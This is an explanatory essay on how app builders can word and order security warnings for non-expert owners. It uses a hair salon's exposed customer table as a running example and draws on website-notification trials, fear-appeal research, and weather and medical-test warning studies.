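The salon owner could understand exactly what a stranger can read in her customer table, worry about it, and still not spend €50 to secure the table, even to avoid a €5,000 loss.

The best evidence on whether warnings lead to repairs comes from trials with website owners, which counted actual repairs, whereas the surveys of students recorded only opinions. Researchers found sites that had the same problem, sent the owners different messages about it, and checked the sites for weeks to see who fixed it. The *remediation rate* is the share of notified owners who fix the problem during the study. None of these trials compared severity labels with consequence statements, and some recipients were professionals.

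### Harm to visitors, broken laws and fines

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics, a service that records how visitors use a site. The owners had not turned on a setting that makes Google shorten each visitor's network address before storing it. Regulators and a German court held that leaving it off broke data protection law. Unlike an open customer table, this mistake did not let attackers steal anything, but it was easy to detect and fairly simple to correct.

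The researchers wrote three versions of the message. One said that the mistake harmed visitors' privacy and didn't mention the law. Another said that it violated the GDPR, and the third added that fines could reach 4% of annual turnover. Each version went out by letter or email, from a computer science group, a university law group or a private citizen. The researchers assigned the 18 combinations at random, and a control group received no message.

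Two months later, 33.9% of owners had fixed the problem after emails from the computer scientists about privacy, compared with 76.3% after letters from the law group about fines. The gap is 42 percentage points, but the two groups differed in sender and medium as well as wording. To isolate the wording, we can average each version over all the senders and both media:

| What the message said | Fixed after about a month | Fixed by the end, after a reminder |
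|---|---|---|
| The mistake harms your visitors' privacy | 30.4% | 45.3% |
| The mistake violates the GDPR | 43.4% | 58.1% |
| The mistake violates the GDPR, and you could be fined | 49.9% | 66.3% |
| No message | 7.0% | 9.2% |

The first column is more reliable because everyone due a reminder letter from the law group got the version about fines by mistake, including owners whose first letter had mentioned only privacy or the GDPR. The final figures for those two versions therefore include some owners who had also read about fines.

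In the first month, the message about visitors' privacy raised the remediation rate by 23 percentage points over no message. Mentioning the law without fines added another 13 points, and mentioning fines as well added 6.5 more. All these differences were statistically significant. So some owners acted when told of a consequence for other people, and more acted when told of a consequence for themselves.

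A letter did 11 points better than an email, and the law group did 6 points better than the computer scientists. Wording mattered more than either, with almost 20 points between the best and worst versions.

Mentioning fines seems to have helped mainly when the message came from lawyers. In the law group's letters, adding fines to the GDPR text raised the first month's rate from 44% to 61%, and in its emails from 34% to 48%. In the private citizen's letters the rate went from 50% to 52%, and in his emails it stayed at 36%. The computer scientists' results also barely changed. Each group had only about 145 to 295 owners, so small differences mean little, but the pattern was the same in letters and emails. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients ask themselves whether the sender can and will do anything if they ignore the message. An app builder or AI assistant isn't going to take the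 salon owner to court, so mentioning fines as well as the law might add little to its warning.

The mistake with the reminders also allowed an unplanned comparison among owners who hadn't reacted to the law group's first letter. Within 24 days of the reminder, 45% of those whose first letter had mentioned fines fixed the problem, compared with 32% of those whose letter had mentioned only the GDPR and 30% of those whose letter had mentioned only privacy. One might expect the opposite, because the reminder was the first warning about fines for the last two groups, while the first group had already ignored one.

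The researchers hadn't planned the comparison and had no firm explanation, but they noticed that some recipients had begun to recognise their messages and no longer read them closely. If app owners do the same, an owner who has seen "row-level security disabled" from a scanner for a month may not read the clear sentence that replaces it, so it would be safer to state the consequence in the first warning.

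The high rates may not carry over to the salon. German owners had reason to take the law seriously, since a competitor can send a non-compliant business a formal warning and bill it for the cost. Many also had an easy fix. Of the owners who fixed the problem, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether, and in a later survey almost 20% said they hadn't known their site used it. The salon owner can't delete her customer table, because she needs it to run the business.

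### Trials where the wording made no clear difference

A later German trial, reported in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam* (Hennig, Veit and colleagues, 2026), dealt with a more serious problem. Attackers had already broken into the websites of businesses, schools, associations and others, and had planted hidden redirects. Anyone who typed in a site's address saw the normal pages, but someone who clicked on certain search results landed on a fake pharmacy or fraudulent casino site. Owners who looked at their own sites saw nothing wrong, just as the salon owner sees bookings coming in as usual.

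The researchers arranged for 581 owners to get an email from a university, their hosting company or the German government's computer emergency team. All the emails described the attack and explained how to check for it with a search engine. Some also warned that the hosting company could block the site or take further action, others warned of damage to the site's reputation, and the rest included no such warning. Owners who neither replied nor fixed the problem got a reminder after two weeks.

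After eight weeks, 58% of the sites were still sending visitors to the attackers' pages. The wording of the email made no significant difference. Over the 56 days of monitoring, the average time to repair was 42.6 days with the neutral email, 40.1 with the threat of blocking and 39.0 with the warning about reputation, compared with 51.6 without any email.

The trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the warnings. Hennig and colleagues had calculated that they needed 400 sites to detect a medium-sized effect in this kind of analysis, but they had 334 after excluding the control group and the sites whose status was unclear.

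In *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues came closer to comparing technical wording with statements of consequence. They wrote to the owners of sites with faults in HTTPS, the system that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. One fault was an incomplete set of certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. Some browsers show visitors a full-page warning instead of the site when they find this fault.

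For this fault, the researchers tested two warnings, each sent to a separate group of 1,000 sites. One focused on the consequences, such as data tampering, visitors losing access, and damage to the site's reputation. The other explained the technical cause in more detail. There was no significant difference in how many owners fixed the fault.

Hennig and colleagues cite this result as evidence that making a problem sound more or less severe has no effect. The comparison was narrower, because both texts told owners that visitors might see a browser warning. A message that says only "row-level security disabled" mentions no consequence at all. The recipients also probably understood more than a salon owner would. One replied that removing old encryption settings could have "dire consequences" and that many platforms didn't offer the recommended ones. Someone who can argue about encryption settings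 can work out the harm from a technical description, so spelling it out tells them little new.

The largest trial found that mentioning possible fines had no significant effect. Utz, Michels and colleagues, in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, tested automated emails on about 159,000 websites in November and December 2021. Most of the sites had privacy problems, such as a missing privacy policy or advertising cookies that ran without consent. The others had left a folder with their program code open to the public, which could expose passwords or keys. One group of owners received emails that mentioned possible fines, another received emails that described only the problem, and a control group received no email until the trial ended.

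Very few owners fixed the problem in the first week. Among sites without a privacy policy, 98.2% still lacked one when the email mentioned fines and 98.4% when it didn't, compared with 98.7% in the control group. Among sites with open code folders, 91.2%, 91.1% and 92.8% still had them open, in the same order.

Owners closed the code folders more often than they added privacy policies, but most of that gap had nothing to do with the emails, because owners who had received no email also closed the folders more often. The gap is therefore weak evidence that owners care more about security than about privacy. However, Utz and colleagues found that recipients took the privacy emails less well. Some saw little reason to act, and others wrongly believed that the law didn't apply to them.

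### Why fines worked in only one of the trials

Whether owners act depends partly on who the flaw would harm. In the Google Analytics trial, the least effective message was about harm to visitors, and the more effective ones were about the owner's own legal position. Similarly, an open customer table harms the salon owner's 1,200 customers first and may never harm her.

That can't be the whole explanation, because blocking a site or damaging its reputation also harms the owner, and neither threat clearly helped in the trial with hacked sites. Fines are an even more obvious harm, yet mentioning them had no significant effect in the largest trial.

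A sentence about fines could not influence many of the owners in that trial, because the emails never reached them. Mail servers accepted at least one email for only 55.5% of the websites the researchers tried to contact. The rate was 87.8% when a program had found an address on the site, but 33.8% when the researchers had to guess general addresses such as "info" or "webmaster". Accepted emails could still end up in a spam folder. Each email linked to a report on the owner's site, and owners viewed 5,731 reports, or about one for every 12 websites whose mail server had accepted an email.

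In the Google Analytics trial, by contrast, three researchers looked up the contact details for every site by hand, and two-thirds of the messages were letters. Letters alone don't explain the result, though. Averaged across the email groups, 24% of owners who were sent a message about visitors' privacy fixed the problem in the first month, compared with 41% of those who were sent one about fines. Evidently, people read enough of those emails for the wording to matter.

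The warnings also differed in how certain the consequences were. A site without the Google Analytics setting was already breaking the law when the letter arrived. Most warnings about hacked sites described something that might happen later, although one hosting company gave a date for suspending the site. Hennig and colleagues concede that their warnings may not have been explicit enough to motivate anyone.

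The repairs also differed in difficulty. To remove a hidden redirect, an owner has to find code that an attacker tried to hide, and two owners told the researchers that they had checked their files and found nothing suspicious. Another expected to pay a programmer for three days of searching, which would cost more than a new website. Making the consequences of doing nothing worse doesn't help much if the owner can't do the repair or can't afford it.

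Nobody has sent the same warnings about one flaw while varying how they were delivered, how certain the consequence was and how hard the repair was, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. All three matter for the salon owner, though, and a builder has more control over delivery and repair than a researcher who writes to strangers.

### When the warning appears inside the builder

Hennig and colleagues telephoned owners whose sites were still hacked after eight weeks, and 42 agreed to an interview. Some of them gave more than one reason for not having fixed the problem. The last column of this table is a judgement about app owners, which nobody has tested:

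| Reason | Owners | If the builder shows the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't receive the email, or didn't remember it | 14 | Solved if she still opens the builder |
| Took it for spam | 11 | Mostly solved, because she knows the sender |
| Thought the problem was already fixed | 11 | A new scan can correct her |
| Didn't think it important enough to act at once | 9 | Remains |
| Couldn't find the problem | 4 | The builder can show her the evidence |
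| Didn't understand the problem | 2 | Depends on the wording |
| Didn't know how to fix it | 2 | The builder can attempt the repair |

The reasons at the top of the table have little to do with how the email described the harm. One owner said he throws away messages marked "important information" because they usually aren't important. Another doubted that a federal office would scan his irrelevant website for free. A third said someone who sells cake on the internet wouldn't have heard of the government's emergency team.

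The interviewed owners aren't typical, since they had all failed to fix their sites and were willing to talk about it. But owners who declined an interview gave similar answers. Of the 168 the researchers reached by phone, 75 said they weren't aware of any email.

A warning inside the builder avoids the spam folder and comes from a company the owner already uses. But she may rarely open the builder once her app is running. If the salon's booking page has worked since March, she has no reason to log in and might not see the warning for months. The builder would still need to email or text her, and she could overlook that message too. The builder could reduce this risk by naming the app and the table and asking her to log in as usual rather than click a link.

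A familiar sender doesn't guarantee action either. Some of the messages in the HTTPS trial came through Google Search Console, a free service that tells website owners how their sites perform in Google searches. These owners had signed up for messages from Google, and they opened about 60% of the researchers' messages. Yet for every type of fault, the repair rate was less than 10 percentage points higher in the notified groups than in the control groups. Even if every extra repair came from someone who had opened the message, fewer than about one in six readers made a repair because of it.

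People responded much better when the consequence was real and had a date. In 2018, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox were about to stop trusting certificates from the company Symantec, and visitors to the affected sites would then see a full-screen warning. Zeng and colleagues sent messages to 665 of these sites and left 50 alone. By the end of the monitoring period, only 12% of the sites in each group still had the old certificates. The messages made no measurable difference because the browser makers' plan and the publicity around it had already persuaded most owners. The trial could have missed a small effect, since its control group had only 50 sites.

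Maass and colleagues describe a similar result from other researchers, who found that emails worked less well than a quarantine that cut infected users off from the internet until they removed the infection.

A builder could also create a real consequence by refusing to publish the salon's next update until the customer table is closed. Blocking the update would be justified for finding A once somebody has confirmed it, but would be a heavy penalty for a false alarm or for finding D, the missing browser instruction.

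The builder can also shorten the time between reading a warning and repairing the flaw. In the Google Analytics trial, every message mentioned a web page where owners could check whether their site still had the problem. About 47% of the notified owners used it. Of those who fixed the problem after a check, a quarter did so within 3.3 minutes of their first check, and half within about two and a quarter hours. The page may not have caused these repairs, because people who had already decided to act were probably more likely to use it. Maass and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which offering such a tool had no significant effect on remediation. Still, 87% of the survey participants who rated the page called it helpful, and it lets owners see whether their repair worked.

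### Adding the owner's own stake

The consequence statement for finding A says what strangers can do to the customers, but not what it means for the owner. The German results are a reason to add that:

> Anyone on the internet can read your customer list without logging in. It holds the names, phone numbers and appointments of 1,200 people. Because you keep these details, the GDPR requires you to protect them. First, ask your builder to let customers see only their own record. Then run the scan again to check that the fix worked.

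The statement includes "because you keep these details" for owners who assume that the law is meant for large companies. It leaves out fines because mentioning them added little when the sender wasn't a lawyer, and because an outsider can't say whether a regulator would fine this salon. Where the GDPR doesn't apply, the writer would need to name the local law or use a different consequence, such as having to tell 1,200 customers about a leak.

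In finding C, a flood of requests can take the site offline, and the owner would lose bookings. The writer can say so in a few words and doesn't need to mention the law.

A sentence about the law could make the owner's priorities worse if a scanner added it to every finding. If all five of the salon's findings ended with "This may violate the GDPR," the owner might repair more of them, which would count as a success in a trial that measured repair rates. But she would have no better idea of which to repair first, and she might begin with the package that never runs in the live app. The notification trials counted repairs of each problem separately, so they can't show whether a message helps an owner put serious flaws before minor ones. The law belongs in the statement for A, and in the one for B if customers' bookings are at risk, but not in the one for E.

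### Storm warnings that describe the damage

Weather services have faced a similar choice between using technical terms and stating consequences. A traditional warning might give the expected wind speed, while an *impact-based* warning describes the wind's likely effects, such as fallen trees and power cuts.

Potter and colleagues surveyed 1,364 New Zealanders about a hypothetical storm for *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions and intended protective actions* (2018). People who read about the impacts were more concerned and better understood what the storm could do, but they were no more likely to say they would protect themselves. Similarly, in Taylor and colleagues' British survey, calling a severe storm unlikely lowered people's concern but did not reliably change their plans.

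Perhaps people need to know what to do as well as what could happen. Weyrich and colleagues (2018) tested weather warnings with and without advice, but they too asked people what they intended to do, and it is easier to state an intention in a survey than to act on it. In a field experiment that Weyrich and colleagues published in 2020, people could actually respond to the warnings, and describing the impacts didn't make them respond more.

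In the weather studies, describing consequences helped people understand the danger and made them more concerned, but neither change reliably led them to act. The owner might act on a clear sentence more readily than they did, because closing the customer table takes her a few minutes and removes the danger, whereas people who heed a storm warning have to interrupt their day for something that may miss them.

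## How to avoid panic and dismissal

If the salon owner reads a clear sentence about her customer table and does nothing, making the sentence more frightening can backfire. She might do something drastic that doesn't help, or decide that the warning is exaggerated and ignore it.

### How people respond to a threat

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to scare people into taking a recommended action. *Cyber Security Fear Appeals* (Renaud and Dupuis, 2019) reviews the main theories of how such messages work. According to one of them, *protection motivation theory*, readers make two judgements about the threat (how bad it would be and whether it could happen to them) and two about the response (whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out).

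Renaud and Dupuis cite an argument that people's judgements of how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them multiply, so if either is zero, they have no motivation to act. A more alarming description of the leak won't persuade an owner who is sure that nobody would attack a hair salon. She needs to hear that a program can search thousands of apps for the same mistake.

The *extended parallel process model* also explains what happens when a warning fails. A reader who judges the threat to be serious may become afraid, and she then considers whether she can do anything about it. If she thinks she can, she tries to control the danger, for example by asking the builder to close the table. Otherwise, she tries to control the fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists some of the ways people do this, including avoiding the subject,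 playing down the threat and rejecting the message.

An owner can understand a warning and still dismiss it because she can't act on it. For example, "Strangers can read your customers' phone numbers. Implement row-level security" gives her good reason to be afraid, but she can't follow the instruction.

The model is less helpful with panic. An owner who takes her site offline over finding D, the missing browser instruction, is trying to control the danger but has overestimated it. A good message therefore has to convey the size of the threat accurately as well as offer a workable response.

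Researchers have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work. Renaud and Dupuis cite a meta-analysis by Floyd and colleagues in which people's belief that they could carry out the recommended action was far more influential than fear. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* cites another meta-analysis, in which fear appeals designed around the extended parallel process model had positive effects on health behaviour. The two results are compatible, because appeals designed around that model include a workable response as well as a threat.

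Few studies have measured whether fear appeals change what people do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

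Security experiments have produced similar results. *When information security depends on font size* found that a prominent, threatening warning caused more fear and stronger intentions to take precautions than a mild, inconspicuous one, though the differences between groups were small. *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, by Dupuis, Renaud and Jennings, found that fear strengthened people's intentions to use better passwords but also left them with largely negative feelings.

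Researchers report that fear works in some fields and fails in others, such as drunk driving, and Renaud and Dupuis warn that nobody yet knows which of these security is more like. They give the example of Scared Straight, a programme that took teenagers with behavioural problems to meet prison inmates. Later studies found that it did harm, although it had sounded sensible. They also ask whether people act while they are frightened and then stop once the fear wears off. This matters less for finding A, the open customer table, because the owner only has to close the table once. It matters more for a scanner that sends her a frightening message every week.

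### When stronger wording leads to worse choices

Some of the best evidence on wording that is too strong comes from tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service began adding descriptions of the likely damage to its warnings. *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) tested such descriptions in two surveys of people living in tornado-prone parts of the country. Each person read one warning, randomly chosen from several levels of expected damage, and said how they would respond.

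At the lower levels, describing worse damage made people more likely to say they would protect themselves, either by sheltering where they were or by leaving home. Beyond a certain point, describing still worse damage no longer increased the overall chance of protective action, but fewer people said they would shelter in place and more said they would leave for somewhere they thought was safer. Ripberger and colleagues point out that this may increase the danger in some storms. One reason is that a car gives next to no protection from even a mild tornado, according to Science News Explores' *Twisters*.

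*Motivators and Important Factors Influencing Tornado Decisions in Oklahoma During May 2013* (Ross, LaDue and Correia) describes three deadly tornado events within two weeks. During the third, so many drivers fled that they clogged interstate highways 60 miles or more from the main storms. The wording of the warnings may have had little to do with their flight, since the earlier tornadoes had given people good reason to be afraid.

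Describing damage doesn't always drive people out of their homes. Casteel (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings*, reports that people decided to shelter in place more often when warnings described the tornado's impact. Casteel compared warnings with and without impacts, whereas Ripberger and colleagues compared milder impacts with worse ones, so both results can be true. Describing what a storm could do seems to help, but making it sound more catastrophic may not.

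The salon owner's equivalent of driving away could be taking the booking page offline. Anyone who has already copied the database key could still request the customer table, so she would lose bookings and might wrongly believe that the list was safe. A more frightened owner might delete the table, along with her only copy of her customers' details. Nobody has tested how app owners respond to increasingly severe wording, but whoever writes the warning about finding A can explain which action works and which tempting ones don't.

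Threats can also lead website owners to spend money needlessly. *Is Personalization Worth It?* (Kriecherbauer, Schwank and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier study in which researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities sent a message that combined a legal argument with a deadline. Some recipients paid for costly legal advice. A deadline is useful when the reader knows what she has to do by then, but otherwise she may pay a professional just to explain the message.

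### Why owners don't believe a warning

Kriecherbauer and colleagues studied 119 German fitness and sports blogs that started Google Analytics before visitors had agreed to any tracking. They emailed 79 of the owners, posing as a reader who was unhappy about the tracking and avoiding legal threats, and did not contact the rest. Two months later, 19% of the notified blogs had fixed the problem, compared with 10% of the others. Emails that mentioned the owner's name and latest post worked no better than generic ones.

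Of the 28 owners who replied, six claimed that their sites respected all privacy principles, and five said that tracking started only after visitors agreed, although the researchers' scans had shown that it started earlier. An owner who sees a consent banner on her site can easily assume it works.

The researchers wrote back to the five who had described the tracking wrongly, explained the mistake and linked to a tool that would check the site. None of the five fixed it. Five people are too few to prove that corrections fail, and some of them may have denied the problem because they didn't want the work. But once an owner has told somebody "my site is fine", she may find it harder to change her mind, so it makes sense to put the evidence in the first message.

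Six owners said they would remove Google Analytics or already had, but only four did. Owners who didn't fix the problem were more likely to have replied (38%) than those who did (27%). Kriecherbauer and colleagues suggest that replying politely may have let people feel they had already shown good will. They didn't test this, but a builder should be careful with an "I'll do it later" button, which could give owners the same feeling.

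Stating consequences clearly can also create doubts. *Contextualized Web warnings, and how they cause distrust* reports a German laboratory experiment by Bartsch, Volkamer and colleagues. In it, 36 people without a security background carried out 12 tasks on the web, five of which were interrupted by warnings. Half the participants saw standard warnings, adapted mainly from Firefox. The other half saw warnings that described what the person was trying to do and what an attacker might do as a result. When someone tried to log in to a bank, for example, the warning said that this was "probably an attack" and that attackers could "plunder your account".

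Participants heeded 46% of the concrete warnings and 17% of the standard ones. When they discussed the risks afterwards, they mentioned losing money more often and a lack of encryption less often.

However, the concrete warnings didn't make people most cautious where the risk was highest, whereas caution with the standard warnings roughly followed the risk levels that the researchers had assigned to the tasks. The likely reason is that the researchers had added boxes to the concrete warnings and highlighted some to show which protections were missing. The bank warning, for the most dangerous task, had one highlighted box, while the warning for joining a social network had three. When participants later read the warnings carefully and sorted them by risk, the boxes no longer distorted the order, and the group with concrete warnings matched the researchers' ranking slightly better than the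 other group. An owner in a hurry could likewise respond to the number of red marks on a scan report rather than to its sentences.

Some participants also distrusted the warnings, especially the concrete ones. They questioned the basis of the risk rating in 13 cases, the stated consequences in eight, and the possibility of the attack in four. One participant thought an employer couldn't get personal data because employers aren't allowed to. The salon owner might make the same mistake and assume customers can't see each other's records because they aren't supposed to.

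Bartsch and colleagues think details cause distrust when people don't understand them, when they clash with what people already believe, or when they seem exaggerated. Even an accurate warning can seem exaggerated if the reader doesn't care about the harm it describes. Overall, people still heeded the concrete warnings far more often, so the distrust is a reason to add proof rather than return to vague wording.

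The warning for finding A proves the flaw by naming the invented customer whose record somebody read from outside the app. The owner typed in that name herself, so it should be hard for her to explain away. Hennig, Neusser and colleagues interviewed 25 people about such notifications and also concluded that being able to verify the message matters most for trust. Timing can matter too. In *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, badly timed warnings made people suspicious of the app that displayed them rather than of the link they were about to click.

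### Telling people when to worry

A warning about a minor finding, by contrast, has to calm the owner without hiding anything from her. Medical laboratories have a similar problem. Patients can often see their test results online before a doctor explains them, usually next to a "standard range". A patient whose result is just outside the range cannot tell whether that is trivial or an emergency.

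*Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, 2018) tested adding a second mark to the chart to show where a result starts to become dangerous, with the words "Many doctors are not concerned until here". The study randomly assigned 1,618 American adults to one of four charts. Participants imagined receiving three results that were slightly outside the standard range, each followed by a much more extreme one. They rated how alarming and urgent each result felt, from 1 to 6.

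The table gives the average for the slight result, then the extreme one, with the difference in brackets:

| What the chart showed | Liver enzyme (ALT) | Kidney test (creatinine) | Platelets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard range only | 4.00, 5.44 (1.44) | 4.09, 4.81 (0.72) | 3.72, 5.26 (1.54) |
| Range and categories such as "borderline high" | 3.96, 5.35 (1.39) | 3.99, 4.58 (0.59) | 3.94, 5.20 (1.26) |
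| Range and a colour gradient | 3.56, 5.39 (1.83) | 3.91, 4.74 (0.83) | 3.73, 5.30 (1.57) |
| Range and the point where doctors become concerned | 3.08, 5.32 (2.24) | 3.52, 4.71 (1.19) | 3.66, 5.09 (1.43) |

The difference in brackets measures how well people distinguished the serious result from the minor one. For the liver and kidney tests, the point of concern produced the largest difference because it made people less worried about the minor result and hardly changed how they felt about the serious one.

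The chart with categories, the closest thing here to a severity label, had the smallest difference on all three tests. Zikmund-Fisher tested the ratings rather than these differences, so the ranking of the four charts is only suggestive. Still, describing a result as "borderline high" didn't let people know whether to call a doctor.

The mark also changed what people planned to do. With only the standard range, 56% said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital about the slightly high liver result. Adding the point of concern lowered this to 35%. The figures for the kidney test were almost the same.

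The method made little difference for platelets, perhaps because even a fairly small drop below the standard range significantly changes the risk. It may work best when there is a wide gap between "unusual" and "dangerous". If so, it should help separate D from A, but it may help less with B and C, which are closer together.

A security finding has no chart, but a sentence can do the same job. For finding D, a first attempt might be:

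> Most live apps have this, and it doesn't expose any customer data.

Telling an owner that "most live apps have this" is weak reassurance, because it could also be true of a flaw that exposes every customer. Most of the AI-built apps that Deng and colleagues audited, for example, had broken access control. A writer should include the phrase only if somebody has counted how many apps have the flaw, and never as the sole reason to stay calm.

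The owner still needs to know what would make the flaw urgent. For D, the sentence could add, "This would be urgent if one click in your app could send money or delete your records." She can check that against her own app, and she will know to reconsider if she later adds online payments.

Doctors can disagree about where to set the threshold for urgency, and the right threshold depends on the patient. The same is true of apps, so the writer should describe what would make a finding urgent rather than rely on one fixed score for everyone.

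### Wording for findings A and D

Here is a warning about finding A that could produce either panic or dismissal:

> URGENT! Your app has a catastrophic security hole, and your customers' private information is in extreme danger. Act now before it's too late!

When a writer uses words like "catastrophic" and "extreme" in place of facts, the owner doesn't learn what is exposed or how many people it affects, and she may suspect that someone is trying to sell her something. The writer can replace each adjective with the fact it stood for. For example, "extreme danger" becomes "anyone can read the names, phone numbers and appointments of 1,200 people." If there is no fact behind the adjective, the writer can delete it.

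Renaud and Dupuis cite evidence that phishing messages work by causing fear, which makes people act without thinking. A genuine warning that also frightens people could look like phishing to a careful owner and rush a less careful one into a bad decision.

The fix belongs next to the threat, so that the owner reads what she can do before she has time to conclude that she can't do anything. Here is a better version:

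> Anyone on the internet can read your customer list without logging in. It holds the names, phone numbers and appointments of 1,200 people. We confirmed this on 3 March by reading the record of "Test Person 4417" from outside the app. Please fix this today. Paste this into your builder: "Let customers see only their own record in the customer table." Then run the scan again. If it still finds the problem, send this message to a developer. Don't delete the list. Taking your booking page offline won't stop people from reading it.

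The second paragraph covers both judgements about the response. She can carry out the instruction, and the new scan shows her whether it worked. If it didn't, she can ask the developer for help, so a failed first attempt doesn't leave her with a threat she can't respond to.

"Today" gives the owner a time frame without inventing an imminent attack. There is some evidence that timing matters. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment in which people responded more when the warning came closer to the bad weather. The writer can't honestly give a date for an attack, because nobody knows when a stranger will look at the salon's table, but the list is open now, which is reason enough to fix it today.

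Finding D needs a time frame as well:

> Your site lacks a setting that stops other websites from showing your booking page inside their own. Someone could use this to trick a logged-in customer into cancelling a booking, but it doesn't let anyone read your customer list. You don't need to do anything today. You can ask your builder to add the setting the next time you change the app, but it should be in place by the end of June. This would be urgent if one click in your app could send money or delete your records.

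The message includes the June date because the salon's app works, and the owner may not change it for years. It also states what could go wrong, so she doesn't have to take "you don't need to do anything today" on trust.

The design of the message should convey the same urgency as its words. If both warnings have a red border and a flashing icon, the owner may never read that D can wait. The participants who responded to highlighted boxes did so even though they also had the right information in front of them.

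### Does reassurance make owners complacent?

Someone might object that an owner who reads "you don't need to do anything today" will overlook the word "today", and that it would be safer to keep her slightly worried about everything.

Zikmund-Fisher's findings are the best available evidence on this. When the point of concern was marked, people rated the extreme test results 0.10 to 0.17 points less urgent on a six-point scale than with the standard range alone, differences small enough that chance could explain them. People weren't too relaxed about the minor results either, since about a third still wanted to contact a doctor urgently about the liver or kidney result.

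The study is limited because the results were imaginary and people saw the minor and extreme ones in a single survey. Nobody has tested whether an owner who gets reassuring messages for six months would still read a serious one carefully. But six months of alarming messages about trivial findings would probably teach her to ignore warnings even faster.

Complacency can also come from what a message leaves out. Renaud and Dupuis point out that when a fear appeal targets one group, people outside that group may conclude they are safe. Similarly, if only finding A has a date for its fix, the owner may assume that finding B, which lets customers change each other's bookings, can wait forever. Each finding therefore needs its own date, even if it is months away.

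The greater danger is reassurance that turns out to be wrong. If nobody has checked whether strangers can read the customer list, the message should say, "We don't yet know whether this exposes customer data. We'll check by Friday."

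## How to order several findings and test the result

The salon owner has a clear sentence about each of five flaws but perhaps only one free evening, so she also needs to know where to start. Most app builders use a severity label to tell her.

### What the builders show now

Lovable's Security view has three labels. "Critical" means a problem needs immediate attention, "Warning" means the owner should review it and fix it if necessary, and "Info" means it is only a suggestion. The label sets the order of the findings. To read the consequence, the owner has to open a finding, which shows a plain explanation headed "What could happen" above the technical details.

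Lovable's severity ratings depend partly on who can open the app. The more thorough of its two scans lowers a finding from Critical to Warning if only members of the owner's workspace can open the app and an attacker would have to sign in to reach the flaw. Leaked keys and flaws that another website could exploit keep their original rating.

Lovable doesn't raise a finding for a package that never runs in the live app, so finding E would disappear from the top of the salon's list. For packages that do run, it raises findings only for flaws rated critical and always labels them Warning. It drops even these if their EPSS score is low, which keeps the list short but may hide a flaw that attackers later use.

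Lovable groups findings by area and lists the area with the most severe finding first. If two areas tie, the one with more findings comes first. This order is crude because one mistake can produce eight findings if it affects eight parts of the app. Eight copies of a modest problem could therefore appear above a single open customer table with the same severity label.

The owner also has to know which checks to run. Lovable automatically checks database rules, packages and certain public tools before publication. It reads the app's own code only in its advanced checks, which someone has to start or, on Enterprise plans, schedule. The automatic checks would probably catch finding A, the open customer table. If the mistake behind finding B, the changeable bookings, is in the app's code, she might not learn of it unless someone runs the advanced checks.

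The app owner can ignore a finding by choosing "This is intended", "I accept this risk" or "This is wrong", or by writing her own reason. Lovable's AI agent remembers these decisions, according to *How Lovable protects your apps automatically* (Lovable, 2026). In the company's own tests, this cut the number of ignored findings by about 20%. However, a mistaken "This is wrong" could also influence later scans.

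Replit, another builder, groups findings by severity in its Security Center and asks the owner to accept, revise or dismiss each one. Its Auto-Protect feature can prepare and test a repair for a flawed package and email her a link to it. She has to switch on both the repairs and the emails, review the repair, apply it and then republish the app. Until she republishes, her customers still use the flawed version.

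According to Bubble's *Issue explorer*, Bubble lists issues in a table. Each row gives the type of problem, the part of the app it affects and a severity of low, medium or high, and the owner clicks on the row to read an explanation. She can hide an issue for two days, seven days or forever. The first two options suit an owner who is busy now, because the issue comes back. She can also rate how private each kind of data is, which is something she knows.

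All three builders leave the owner some decisions she can't make well. Lovable tells her to review the changes its AI makes, and Replit lets her inspect a repair before applying it, but she can't read the changes or the repair. She can still check the result by asking someone outside the app to request the invented customer's record again.

### Four ways to show the salon's list

The owner can receive the same five findings in four formats. The scores and labels below come from the CVSS calculations. D is last because it has no score.

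| Format | Order she sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Score | E 9.8; A and C 7.5; B 6.5; D unscored | What the numbers mean for her salon |
| Severity label | E critical; A and C high; B medium; D none | Which "high" to start with, and whether "critical" applies to her |
| Consequence statement | No set order | How to rank five harms |
| Combination | Now: A, B. Before the next update: C. When convenient: D, E | Whether the reasons fit what she knows about her business |

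In the combination, the builder or scanner sets the order by the action needed, and the consequence gives the reason:

> **Do now**
>
> 1. Make your customer list private. Anyone on the internet can read the names, phone numbers and appointments of 1,200 people.
> 2. Restrict who can change bookings. Anyone who signs up for an account can change other customers' bookings.
>
> **Do before your next update**
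>
> 3. Ask your hosting company whether it blocks floods of requests. A flood could stop online bookings, but it wouldn't reveal customer details.
>
> **Do when convenient**
>
> 4. Add a missing browser setting. Without it, another website could trick a logged-in customer into cancelling a booking.
> 5. Update a package that helps to build your app. It has a flaw, but your visitors can't reach it.

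Each item would also include its date, test result and instruction. If the app weren't live yet, the middle heading would be "Do before launch", and A and B would move there, because flaws in an empty customer table can't harm anyone until customers start using the app.

The combination is probably the best choice on the existing evidence, though nobody has tested it. The Texas students rated a leak as worse than an outage, but they gave most of the 50 harms similar ratings, so an owner with a long list probably needs help with the order. She also needs the reasons for that order so that she can catch mistakes. If the scanner mistook the salon's price list for private data and put it under "Do now", she couldn't tell from the label, but she would see the mistake at once if she read "anyone on the internet can read your prices".

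The headings won't help the owner prioritize if every finding ends up under "Do now". Numbering the findings helps, because an owner with four urgent ones still knows which to fix first. The security profession already has a method for deciding the order.

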